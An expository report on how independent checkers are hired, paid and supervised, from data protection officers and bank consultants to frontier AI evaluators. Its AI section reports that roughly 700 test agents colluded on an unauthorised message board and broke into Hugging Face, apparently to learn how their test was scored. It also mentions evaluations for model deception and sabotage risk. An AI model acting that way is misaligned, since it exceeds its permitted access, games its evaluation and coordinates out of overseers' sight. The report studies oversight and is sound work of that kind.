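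Two better-known fines concern DPOs with conflicting jobs. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecommunications company Proximus €50,000 because its internal DPO was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. According to the DPO Centre, which sells outsourced DPO services, the authority thought the head of three departments was likely to decide why and how those departments used personal data. The Belgian inspectors had also accused Proximus of not involving the DPO enough in discussions of data breaches, but the authority's decision-making chamber rejected that charge.

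The Berlin authority announced a larger fine, of €525,000, in September 2022, though it was not yet final. The fined company was a subsidiary of an online retail group, and its DPO was also managing director of two other companies in the group. Those companies handled personal data for the subsidiary, so he was supposed to supervise work that he managed himself. The authority had issued a warning in 2021 and imposed the fine after finding that nothing had changed. Because the DPO came from inside the group but held his management jobs outside the fined subsidiary, the case does not fit neatly into either category. He was not, however, an independent provider with clients of his own.

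### Whether outsourcing makes a DPO more independent

Providers can reasonably argue that outsourcing avoids conflicts like the one at Proximus, because an outside DPO has no department to defend and no hope of promotion by the client's managers. A DPO who works for many organisations may also have seen more data breaches than an employee of one. They can also afford to lose any single client if each accounts for a small share of their income.

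The same provider still depends on its clients as a group, and a reputation for strictness could lose it more clients than the one it criticised. It may also hope to sell legal advice, training or software, and it needs new contracts as old ones expire. Outsourcing can therefore remove the conflict between an employee's two jobs but still leave a financial one. Whether that is an improvement probably depends on the employee's other duties. An outsider with enough hours could be more independent than a finance director who also serves as DPO, but less independent than a full-time employee whom the law protects from dismissal.

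None of the surveys, rulings or enforcement cases described here measures whether external DPOs raise more problems than internal ones or are right more often. Comparing the number of cases doesn't show this either, because authorities can see from an organisation chart that a DPO is also a director, but an outside DPO's reluctance to upset a client leaves no such record. This may partly explain the prominent fines for conflicts of interest among internal DPOs.

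Organisations also choose whether to outsource the DPO role or employ someone to do it. A small company with simple data may outsource, while a hospital group may employ a full-time specialist. If the hospital group's DPO raised ten times as many objections, that could be because the group had ten times as many risky projects. A fair comparison would need organisations of similar size and type, a record of the advice each DPO gave, and an independent judgement of what each DPO should have noticed.

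### Evidence on protection from dismissal

The highest rate of reported dismissals and penalties in the European survey was 4.35 per cent. This matches the result for the EU institutions, where 3 of 69 respondents said that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. DPOs there have the strongest legal protection of any in the survey. Three cases are too few to show that the protection backfires, and the questionnaire there also went to DPOs, who are more likely than their employers to report retaliation.

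Even so, some DPOs may have held back. Eighteen DPOs at the EU institutions left blank a question about how much of their working time they could spend on the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor said they may have feared the consequences of an honest answer.

The CNIL investigated 15 organisations in France and found no DPO who had been penalised or dismissed for doing the job, but most of the organisations had nothing in place to prevent it. Some had addressed the issue in an engagement letter, which sets out the DPO's tasks and working conditions. The CNIL publishes a template for this letter. Such a letter could commit a client to giving reasons for not renewing an outside DPO's contract, though the GDPR does not require this.

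The CNIL also pointed to a 2023 study by Bruno Rasle, a former DPO, who interviewed 26 DPOs in serious difficulty. Some were isolated at work, and others had lost their jobs. Because Rasle looked for DPOs in trouble, the study cannot show how common such treatment is, but it is a reason to treat the survey's low figures with caution.

Authorities rarely find these cases on their own. The CNIL reported that it is hard to know which organisations to investigate unless a current or former DPO formally complains. Estonia's authority investigated whether an organisation had unlawfully removed its DPO, and closed the case with a warning. Outside DPOs who lose a contract may be even less likely to complain than employees, because they need other organisations to hire them.

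Researchers could test whether stronger protection against dismissal makes DPOs more willing to object by comparing recorded objections in Germany, where dismissal requires a serious reason, with those in countries that have only the GDPR's protection. However, many of the records they would need do not exist. The median share of respondents who said the organisation always documented its reasons for rejecting the DPO's advice was 34.6 per cent. Nine of the 14 Czech ministries in the survey did not document their reasons at all. Hungary's authority found that most DPOs in its survey had never carried out an internal audit or had left no record of one.

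## Case records of compliance consultants

A DPO's advice often leaves no record, but a consultant who writes a report for a regulator usually leaves drafts and emails. An investigator who obtains them can compare the first draft with the version the regulator received and see who asked for the changes. Between 2013 and 2015, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers licensed in the state, penalised three large consultancies over reports they had changed.

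### Three altered reports in New York

The three consultancies worked for two foreign banks that processed dollar payments in New York. Such banks must watch for money laundering and stop payments that break US sanctions on countries such as Iran and Sudan. Both banks had evaded the sanctions by wire stripping, or deleting the details in a payment message that would identify a sanctioned customer. The lawyer Zagaris (2016) describes all three cases, and the table gives the main facts.

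| | Deloitte | PwC | Promontory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Standard Chartered | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | Standard Chartered |
| Who hired the firm | The bank, under an agreement with regulators | The bank, for its own inquiry | The bank's lawyers |
| Period of the work | 2004–2005 | 2007–2008 | 2010–2011 |
| Settlement with DFS | June 2013 | August 2014 | August 2015 |
| Payment | $10 million | $25 million | $15 million |
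| Break from new work that needed DFS's cooperation | One year | Two years | Six months |

Standard Chartered agreed in 2004 to have an independent firm review its controls against money laundering, and chose a unit of Deloitte. According to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*, Deloitte planned to include a recommendation about how banks could manipulate payment messages to evade such controls. It dropped the recommendation from the final report, mainly because Standard Chartered objected. The bank was using such methods itself, and later settled charges that it had processed about $250 billion for Iranian customers between 2001 and 2007. A senior Deloitte employee also broke state law by emailing the bank two confidential reports about other clients.

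The change came to light while DFS was investigating the bank. In its August 2012 order against Standard Chartered, DFS quoted a Deloitte partner's email about drafting a "watered-down version" of the report. When Deloitte settled the following year, it pointed out that DFS had found no evidence that the firm knew of the bank's alleged crimes or helped conceal them.

PwC's report changed more drastically. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired the firm in June 2007 to search its past payments for any that involved sanctioned countries, so that the bank could report them to regulators. In the eleventh month of the twelve-month job, PwC discovered that the bank had written instructions telling staff to strip payment messages. Weeks earlier, at a meeting with regulators, the bank had denied having such a policy. The discovery meant that PwC might have been searching incomplete data. PwC warned in its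 draft report that it would have used a different approach, with a deeper forensic investigation, if it had known about the instructions from the start.

The bank asked PwC to remove the warning. PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data. According to Posner (2014), the bank's lawyers virtually dictated the wording. PwC also deleted an English translation of the instructions and information about possible misuse of the bank's sanctions-screening software. A PwC director had suggested in emails that further analysis might reveal wrongdoing and was best avoided. PwC later promoted him, though Posner notes that it cut his pay by 20 per cent when it learned of his conduct.

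Regulators lifted an earlier order against Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi in late 2008, which allowed it to buy a $9 billion stake in Morgan Stanley. They might have hesitated if they had read the original warning. The bank had already paid $250 million over the payments themselves when DFS investigated PwC. It then paid another $315 million, according to American Banker, for misleading regulators and pressing PwC to weaken the report. PwC told Bloomberg that its detailed report had disclosed the relevant facts it learned after the search. Posner cautions that the settlement gives only one side and barely discusses whether PwC had a reasonable basis for its final position.

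Promontory made smaller but more numerous changes. It had advised Standard Chartered on sanctions since 2009, and in April 2010 the bank's lawyers hired it to identify payments that might have violated sanctions. Promontory earned $54.5 million from that project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal* quotes an email in which a senior analyst said the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

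In one draft, Promontory wrote that certain payments should be called to the authorities' attention. After one of the bank's lawyers suggested toning this down, it wrote instead that the payments might interest the authorities. At the lawyers' request, it also replaced the label "potential violations" with a much longer and vaguer phrase. Some changes were Promontory's own idea. One of its managing directors had the heading "New Potential Violations" changed to "Highlights of Changes", and an analyst asked colleagues to replace the table title "missed terms" with something more "sterile".

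DFS relied partly on Promontory's work when it settled with Standard Chartered in 2012. A year later it began investigating Promontory, collecting thousands of documents and questioning seven current and former employees under oath. Promontory replied that DFS had taken a handful of emails out of context, and that the two-year investigation had found no substantive errors in its review of about 131,000 transactions.

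That is a reasonable defence of the transaction data, but a report can list every payment correctly and still mislead readers about their meaning. DFS found that Promontory had left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing. Some of the other edits are easier to defend, because whether a payment broke sanctions is a legal question, and a bank's lawyer may fairly object when a consultant calls it a potential violation. Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* accused DFS of overreaching. Promontory's lawyer argued that DFS itself had a conflict of interest, because its former head, Benjamin Lawsky, had left to start a consultancy that might gain from a rival's suspension.

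Promontory refused to admit that it had lacked independence. In its 2015 settlement with DFS, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, it accepted only that some of its actions did not meet the regulator's "current requirements" for consultants, which leaves open whether it had met the standards of 2010.

Payments of this size probably would not deter a firm that cared only about money. An unnamed source in Comsure's *Deloitte to pay NY $10 million for misconduct over Standard Chartered* (2013) said that Deloitte's payment was about twice what it had earned from the work, which implies fees of roughly $5 million. But Deloitte paid eight years after the work ended. At the 10 per cent discount rate used in the earlier example, the $10 million was worth about $4.7 million when the work ended, slightly less than the fees. Promontory paid back little more than a quarter of its income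 from the project. Fees may overstate the gain from giving in (G), because a firm that refused an edit might not lose the whole contract. These figures also leave out any business that the firms lost during their suspensions, though Comsure's source said that Deloitte's suspension affected few engagements.

### The code of conduct

As part of its settlement, Deloitte accepted a code of conduct that DFS intended to apply to any independent consultant a bank hires under a DFS order or agreement. Accounting Today sets out its main requirements:

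- The bank and the consultant disclose all work the consultant has done for the bank in the past three years.
- Their contract states that the conclusions must rest on the consultant's own judgement.
- The final report names everyone at the bank who commented substantively on drafts.
- The consultant tells DFS about any material disagreement with the bank.
- The bank and the consultant keep a record of recommendations that the bank did not adopt, and give it to DFS.
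- DFS meets the consultant at least once a month, if necessary without the bank.
- The consultant has procedures to protect confidential supervisory information.

PwC adopted similar reforms, along with training and a handbook on confidential information. Promontory agreed to document every change that a client or its lawyers suggested to a report for DFS.

DFS does not license consultants, but it can stop them from seeing confidential supervisory information about New York banks. Almost all consulting for the banks it regulates requires this information, so losing access can cost a firm far more than a fine.

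The code makes it riskier for a consultant to change a report at a client's request, because DFS would know whom to question. Its duty to report disagreements is a weaker safeguard, since a consultant who gives in immediately may have no disagreement to report. Promontory's duty to log changes covers that case, but not changes a consultant makes because it expects the client to object. The code also applies only to work that DFS has required. It would probably not have covered PwC's report for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, which the bank described as a voluntary investigation. The code also lets the bank choose and pay the consultant, unlike the Gujarat scheme, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from pooled fees.

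### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In 2010, evidence emerged that American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and foreclose on borrowers who fall behind, had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. In 2011, federal bank regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to find borrowers harmed by foreclosure errors in 2009 and 2010 and recommend compensation. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible for this program, called the Independent Foreclosure Review.

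The servicers proposed the consultants, and regulators checked the consultants' independence and approved their contracts. In May 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

By November 2012 the servicers had paid the consultants $1.9 billion, and no borrower had received anything, according to the Treasury inspector general's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks’ Use* (2017). Consultants for the 11 servicers that first agreed to end their reviews had finished about 14 per cent of the files they planned to examine. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports the OCC's estimates that the remaining work would cost at least another $2 billion and uncover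 harm that might lead to about $1.2 billion in compensation.

Regulators therefore ended most of the reviews in 2013. Fifteen servicers, including two that had joined later, agreed to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers. Most payments depended on the type of loan and how far the foreclosure had gone, not on whether anyone had found an error. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged just under $900.

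The loan reviews were difficult. A loan file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review took up to 50 hours. Consultants also had to account for different state laws and loan programmes. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. Regulators issued guidance during the reviews, so reviewers sometimes had to retrain and go back over files they had already finished.

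GAO found that borrowers with similar problems might have received different treatment depending on who reviewed their servicer. Consultants sampled loans from each category they reviewed and looked further if they found enough errors. Regulators had specified the precision of the samples but not the error rate consultants should expect, so sample sizes ranged from about 100 to about 370 loans. One consultant would investigate further after a single error, and another only after five.

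If 1 per cent of the loans in a category contain an error, a consultant who samples 100 loans and looks further after finding one error has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so. A consultant who samples 370 and looks further only after finding five errors has about a 31 per cent chance. Both rules are defensible tests of whether the error rate is below 3 per cent, but they are not interchangeable when the aim is to find as many harmed borrowers as possible.

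The preliminary rates of financial harm ranged from zero to 23.9 per cent across servicers. Some servicers may have made far more mistakes than others, or some consultants may have looked harder. The rates don't show which explanation is right, because the consultants differed in which kinds of files they reviewed first and in how many they had finished. The consultant for the servicer with the highest rate had finished 57 per cent of the planned files, while the consultant for one of the servicers with a rate of zero had finished less than 2 per cent.

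GAO suggested that each consultant could have reviewed a random sample of all eligible borrowers to estimate how many suffered harm. Regulators could then have compared that estimate with the number the consultant found. Most consultants did plan such a sample, but the sizes ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans, and regulators had not designed the samples for this comparison. A second team rechecking the work could also have caught a consultant who overlooked errors in both samples.

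The review is stronger evidence of poor planning than of capture. Daniel Stipano, a senior OCC lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had underestimated the scale of the work and planned it poorly (Stipano, 2013). A consultant that bills for its time can also gain from a long and thorough review, even one that embarrasses the client. The servicers' control over hiring may have led some consultants to find less harm, but GAO did not re-review the files to test this.

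### Federal rules for consultants

The OCC published its own standards in *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013). A bank must check a consultant's independence, expertise and resources before hiring it for a case involving serious violations of law, fraud or harm to customers. The OCC reviews those checks, the contract and the work plan, and can object to the choice. The bank still proposes the consultant and pays it.

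The Treasury's inspector general examined five cases from the first year and a half. OCC staff had generally followed the procedures, though in one case they skipped a senior official's required review of the consultant's independence. Only one of the five supervision plans specifically mentioned the consultant. The inspector general checked whether staff followed the procedures but did not test whether the consultants' conclusions were right.

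The OCC has less power over consultants than over banks. Stipano said that to act against a consultant, it must prove knowing or reckless misconduct that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm to the bank. But a consultant that hides a bank's violations may help the bank, at least for a while, and harm other people. A 2008 court decision had also made it harder for the OCC to act against outside firms, and Stipano asked Congress to change the law.

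Stipano also described better results. Over ten years, consultants hired under OCC orders had searched banks' old transactions for signs of money laundering, which led the banks to file or correct thousands of reports covering about $23 billion in suspicious activity. This is some evidence that consultants will report unwelcome facts about a bank that pays them, but it comes from the agency that ordered the work and does not show how much the consultants missed.

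### When an authority has more control

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, consultancy or law firm. Originally, the firm under review hired the reviewer, subject to the regulator's approval. Since 2013 the regulator can also appoint the reviewer directly and charge the firm, which separates payment from appointment, much as Coffee proposed for credit ratings. When the firm hires the reviewer, the contract must let the reviewer speak to the regulator.

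Promontory's British arm led one of the best-known reviews, which the Financial Conduct Authority ordered in 2014. It examined how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty, and concluded that inappropriate treatment was widespread. Promontory had softened its language for another bank, but this report was very critical. The regulator's stronger role may have helped, but the two jobs also differed in staff, subject and country. The authority publishes counts of the reviews it orders, but these can't show whether reviewers are more accurate when the regulator appoints them.

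In the United States, a company that settles a criminal or regulatory case may have to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether the company is keeping its promises. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor reports to the authorities. Standard Chartered had to accept one under its 2012 settlement with the New York Department of Financial Services. The monitor found undisclosed failures in the bank's system for detecting suspicious payments. In August 2014 the bank paid a further penalty of $300 million and suspended some of its dollar business.

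Unlike Deloitte and Promontory, this monitor told DFS things that the bank would have preferred to keep quiet. It also had a different incentive, because DFS extended the monitor's term by two years after it found problems. A monitor who depends on the authorities for work may exaggerate faults to please them or to prolong the job. According to Zagaris, the American Bar Association's 2015 standards therefore require monitors to be independent of both the company and the government.

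Government control over appointments can also create favouritism. In 2007 the federal prosecutor in New Jersey chose the consultancy of John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general, for a monitorship worth tens of millions of dollars. After criticism, the Justice Department adopted rules in 2008 that required a committee to consider candidates and a senior official to approve the selection. Under its Criminal Division's later procedures, the company being monitored nominates three candidates and says which it prefers, and officials may reject all three. Since 2023, the company has also had to agree not to hire the monitor for at least three years after the monitorship ends.

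The Criminal Division revised its policy on monitors in May 2025, mainly to reduce costs. Prosecutors should now require a monitor only when the expected benefits outweigh the cost and burden to the company. They must cap the monitor's hourly rates and approve a budget, and the government, company and monitor must meet at least twice a year. These limits might have helped control spending in the Foreclosure Review. But they could also stop a monitor from following up an unexpected problem, unless officials agree to raise the budget.

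There is little evidence on whether monitors change companies. In December 2009 GAO reported that the Justice Department had no performance measures for judging how well its settlements with companies worked. Comparing later offences at companies with and without monitors would not be enough to show whether monitors work, because prosecutors tend to impose them on the companies they trust least.

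### Outsourced compliance officers and security certifiers

An outsourced chief compliance officer works for the client all year round, and usually no regulator has ordered the hiring. In November 2015 the SEC's examiners published findings from nearly 20 examinations of investment advisers and funds that had outsourced the role. The compliance officers who did well were in frequent contact with the client, often in person, and had enough support and access to its records. Others relied on generic checklists, rarely visited the client, or had little authority there. Some could not describe the client's main risks, and some clients had procedures that did not match their business.

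These weaknesses resemble those of external data protection officers with too many clients. The SEC's nearly 20 examinations are too few to show how common the weaknesses are, and the SEC did not compare outsourced compliance officers with in-house ones at similar firms.

In 2017 the SEC suspended an outsourced compliance officer for a year and fined him $30,000 over a regulatory filing that overstated the assets his clients managed by about $119 million. He had relied on an estimate from a client's chief investment officer without adequately checking it. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to please the client. In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring investment advisers to vet and monitor outside firms that perform important functions for them, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

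When customers ask a software company for proof that their data will be safe, the company often provides a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. The company chooses and pays the accounting firm, and may also buy software that helps it gather the evidence. In 2026 Delve, a start-up that sells such software, faced public allegations about the reliability of its compliance work, which it denied. The allegations do not establish how an auditor reached any particular opinion. An investigator could find out by comparing the evidence behind a sample of reports with the companies' systems.

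### Why cases cannot give a rate

Stipano testified that the OCC required outside consultants in about 190 of its 600 formal enforcement actions from 2008 to 2012. Comparing the three New York cases with this number does not show that altered reports are rare, because the New York cases involved a different regulator and partly different years, and nobody compared drafts with final reports across the OCC's 190 cases. The public record could look much the same whether consultants had softened 10 of those reports or 100.

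The known cases were also unusually easy to find, because DFS was already investigating both banks for serious sanctions violations and employees had described their motives in emails. A consultant who agrees on the wording by telephone, or never writes down the unwelcome conclusion, leaves much less evidence. But regulators have little reason to publicise the many reports that consultants wrote honestly.

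Outsiders can rarely check consultants' work. Scantling (2017, *Promontory Reports Involving Standard Chartered Bank*) asked the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) for Promontory's reports under the state's freedom of information law, but DFS refused because state banking law makes them confidential.

A regulator could estimate the rate by comparing drafts with final reports in a random sample of past engagements. Reviewers would have to decide whether each change made the report less accurate, since clients also correct real mistakes, and they would judge this best without knowing who had asked for the change. The logs that Promontory agreed to keep would make such a study easier, although they would not show anything the consultant had decided not to write.

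## How AI evaluators are appointed, paid and supervised

Outside evaluators have tested frontier AI models for several years, mostly without any law requiring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they work. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. His co-authors include staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and his co-authors relied on their own experience where they found no published source, so much of the account is testimony from people who do this work or want more of it. They know the arrangements well but would also gain from better terms for evaluators.

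Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far less. Private evaluators tend to specialise. For example, Apollo Research looks for deception by AI models and SecureBio assesses biological risks.

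OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but usually did not name them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release.

### Terms set by private contract

A developer decides whether to have an outside evaluation. If it does, it negotiates a confidential contract with each evaluator, covering what the evaluator may test, what access it gets and what it may publish. Regulators and the public rarely see these contracts. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published with a new model. Many system cards give few details of the evaluators' methods.

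A developer can use these terms to shape the result without asking anyone to change a finding. Suppose it invites an evaluator to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but not whether thieves could steal the model. The report on biological weapons may be accurate, but readers may still think the model is safer than it is.

According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before a model's release, and sometimes have only days to test it. An evaluator who finds something worrying two days before a launch has little time to confirm it. Aviation certification, by comparison, takes months.

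When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had shared sensitive information and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the report. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. A company that can withhold approval has more power over a report than one that can only correct errors. OpenAI may have used that power only to protect its secrets, but outsiders would need to see the drafts to know. New York's investigators had drafts of Promontory's reports when they examined its work for Standard Chartered.

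Evaluators also need developers to let them test the next model. Brundage and colleagues write that this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lose them access. Access is then part of the gain from a favourable verdict (G in the honesty condition), even for an evaluator that charges nothing. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how often such pressure changes a finding.

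AI evaluators have few developers to work for, so losing one matters far more to them than losing one corporate borrower did to a rating agency. Suppose an evaluator depends equally on five developers and would lose half its future work if a false verdict were exposed. If an honest verdict would lose it one developer, and so a fifth of that work, honesty is in its financial interest only if the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent.

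Other incentives favour candour. There are few respected evaluators, so a developer that dropped one after a critical report would struggle to replace it, and people would notice. Many evaluators also chose the job because they worry about AI. Some of their donors share that worry, which could lead evaluators to overstate a model's dangers.

### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with "black-box" access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its written reasoning. "White-box" access covers all of the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Evaluators may also need material from outside the model, such as training data, source code and company records.

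Most evaluators have only black-box access. In the most in-depth trials that Brundage and colleagues knew of, developers also provided some written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, a limited set of internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances about particular facts. Evaluators rarely or never saw training data or the model's internals.

Even black-box testing can go wrong. A developer may update the model halfway through the evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when its servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. It may also limit how many questions the evaluator can send. Developers often refuse to promise not to train on the test questions, and a model trained on them may score better on the next test without being any safer. Factories in Gujarat could run their pollution controls just for the auditor's visit. A change to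 an AI model may be accidental, but it can likewise mean that the evaluator tested a different system from the one in use.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit can establish. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Until then, evaluators have to take some of what a developer tells them on trust. An evaluator relying on a company's own statements could easily miss something like the drilling incident that Vale played down at Brumadinho.

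Repeating an evaluation is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that designing tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remains very difficult. According to Brundage and colleagues, small differences in how two teams set up the same test can produce substantially different results. So if a second team got different results, a regulator could not assume that the first had favoured its client. The regulator would have to ask both teams to run the same test on the same version of the model.

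### Donors, developers and governments

Private evaluators generally depend on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR's stated policy has been to rely on donations and take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. In November 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

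A fee that does not depend on the result removes the most obvious reason to be lenient, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again. Refusing all fees reduces the pressure to be lenient further, but the evaluator still depends on developers for access, and free computing credits can be valuable if it runs thousands of tests. Apollo Research has 15 to 20 staff, so losing one large developer would probably harm it more than it would harm a government institute.

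Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer cannot cut their budgets, but it can refuse them access because much of their testing before release depends on voluntary cooperation. Brundage and colleagues count the British and American institutes' tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among the better examples of access, which suggests that a government's standing or security clearances may help its institute get access. Governments also have their own interests. They tend to study the risks that matter most to national security, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a damaging report. The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most, but still a limited amount.

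People also move between these organisations. Some senior staff at the British institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could go back. The studies of credit analysts found that they were less accurate about a future employer in their last months before moving, which suggests watching how AI evaluators treat a future employer in the same period. No comparable study exists for AI evaluators.

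### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, launched a test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its very hard, unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the project.

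Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that its contract had stopped it from disclosing that role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

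When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The released model differed from the one that OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set. Because of these differences, the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders also could not confirm the original score.

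The 50 withheld solutions work as a partial back-check. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions its developer had seen than on these 50, that would suggest it had learned from those solutions. But the check can detect only a large gap. On a set of 50, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would typically score about 6 percentage points above or below 25% by chance alone.

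Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed the problems or the scores. The harm came from the secrecy, because OpenAI's contract prevented disclosure. Disclosure helps most when people can act on it, and here mathematicians could have declined to take part, and readers could have waited for an independent test before trusting the score.

### METR and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published its report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

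These findings embarrassed OpenAI, so METR was evidently able to publish unwelcome facts. But an outsider could hardly reconstruct what hundreds of agents wrote and reasoned without the company's records, so the terms of such an investigation matter as much as the investigator's honesty. The investigator needs to be able to choose which records to read, question staff, and publish without the company's approval. A critical report on a known incident is also weaker evidence of independence than one on a problem nobody had heard of, because the company has less left to hide.

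The scope of an inquiry also matters, because a study of how agents behaved might not cover the company's decisions. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster model testing, and the testing did not get the appropriate security checks.

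METR has also done work that looks more like an audit. Anthropic asked it to comment on a report about the risk of sabotage by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR reviewed the company's methods and evidence. For another analysis, it read the full version of a safety document and told the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. This check requires little of the developer and is useful because readers of the published version cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

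### Standards without a law

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, AVERI, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

An evaluator that insists on good terms when others don't may lose the work to a rival. A shared standard could limit opinion shopping, because a developer couldn't avoid the terms by switching if every competent evaluator insisted on them. But AEF-1 has no legal force, and a developer can hire a consultancy that ignores it. The forum's members also wrote the standard for themselves. Brundage and colleagues, several of whose organisations are forum members, call it promising but less developed than the rules in older industries.

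Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives a developer an easier way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, including after release. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and in some cases can go without one. One exception covers a model that is similarly safe to another that has already been through the process. Another applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The search could fail because the field is small, but a developer that offered little time and poor access might also receive few applications. The EU's rule on considering smaller rating agencies had a similar weakness.

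The AI Act itself provides a stronger safeguard by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluator that knew the Commission might repeat its work would face a higher chance of exposure (p), as auditors in Gujarat did under back-checks. The effect depends on whether the Commission uses this power often enough for evaluators to expect it.

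### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). It passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which included yearly audits, in 2024. The transparency law that California passed the next year requires developers only to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

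Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin a year later, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the developer must hire a qualified, independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer. It also says that within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be public, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general must receive the results.

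Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act's audit requirement as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. The auditor verifies whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which the Act requires each large developer to publish and update every year. The developer writes the framework, though it must cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models. If a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for biological risks, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place without deciding whether they were demanding enough. An accurate audit of a weak framework would still leave the public poorly protected.

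The ban on financial interests would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It cannot sensibly cover the audit fee, because the developer has to hire an auditor. How the ban applies to other services the auditor sells matters more, because the studies of raters and auditors linked such sales to leniency. A firm that audits an AI developer and hopes to sell it security consulting later has a conflict of interest even if it owns no shares.

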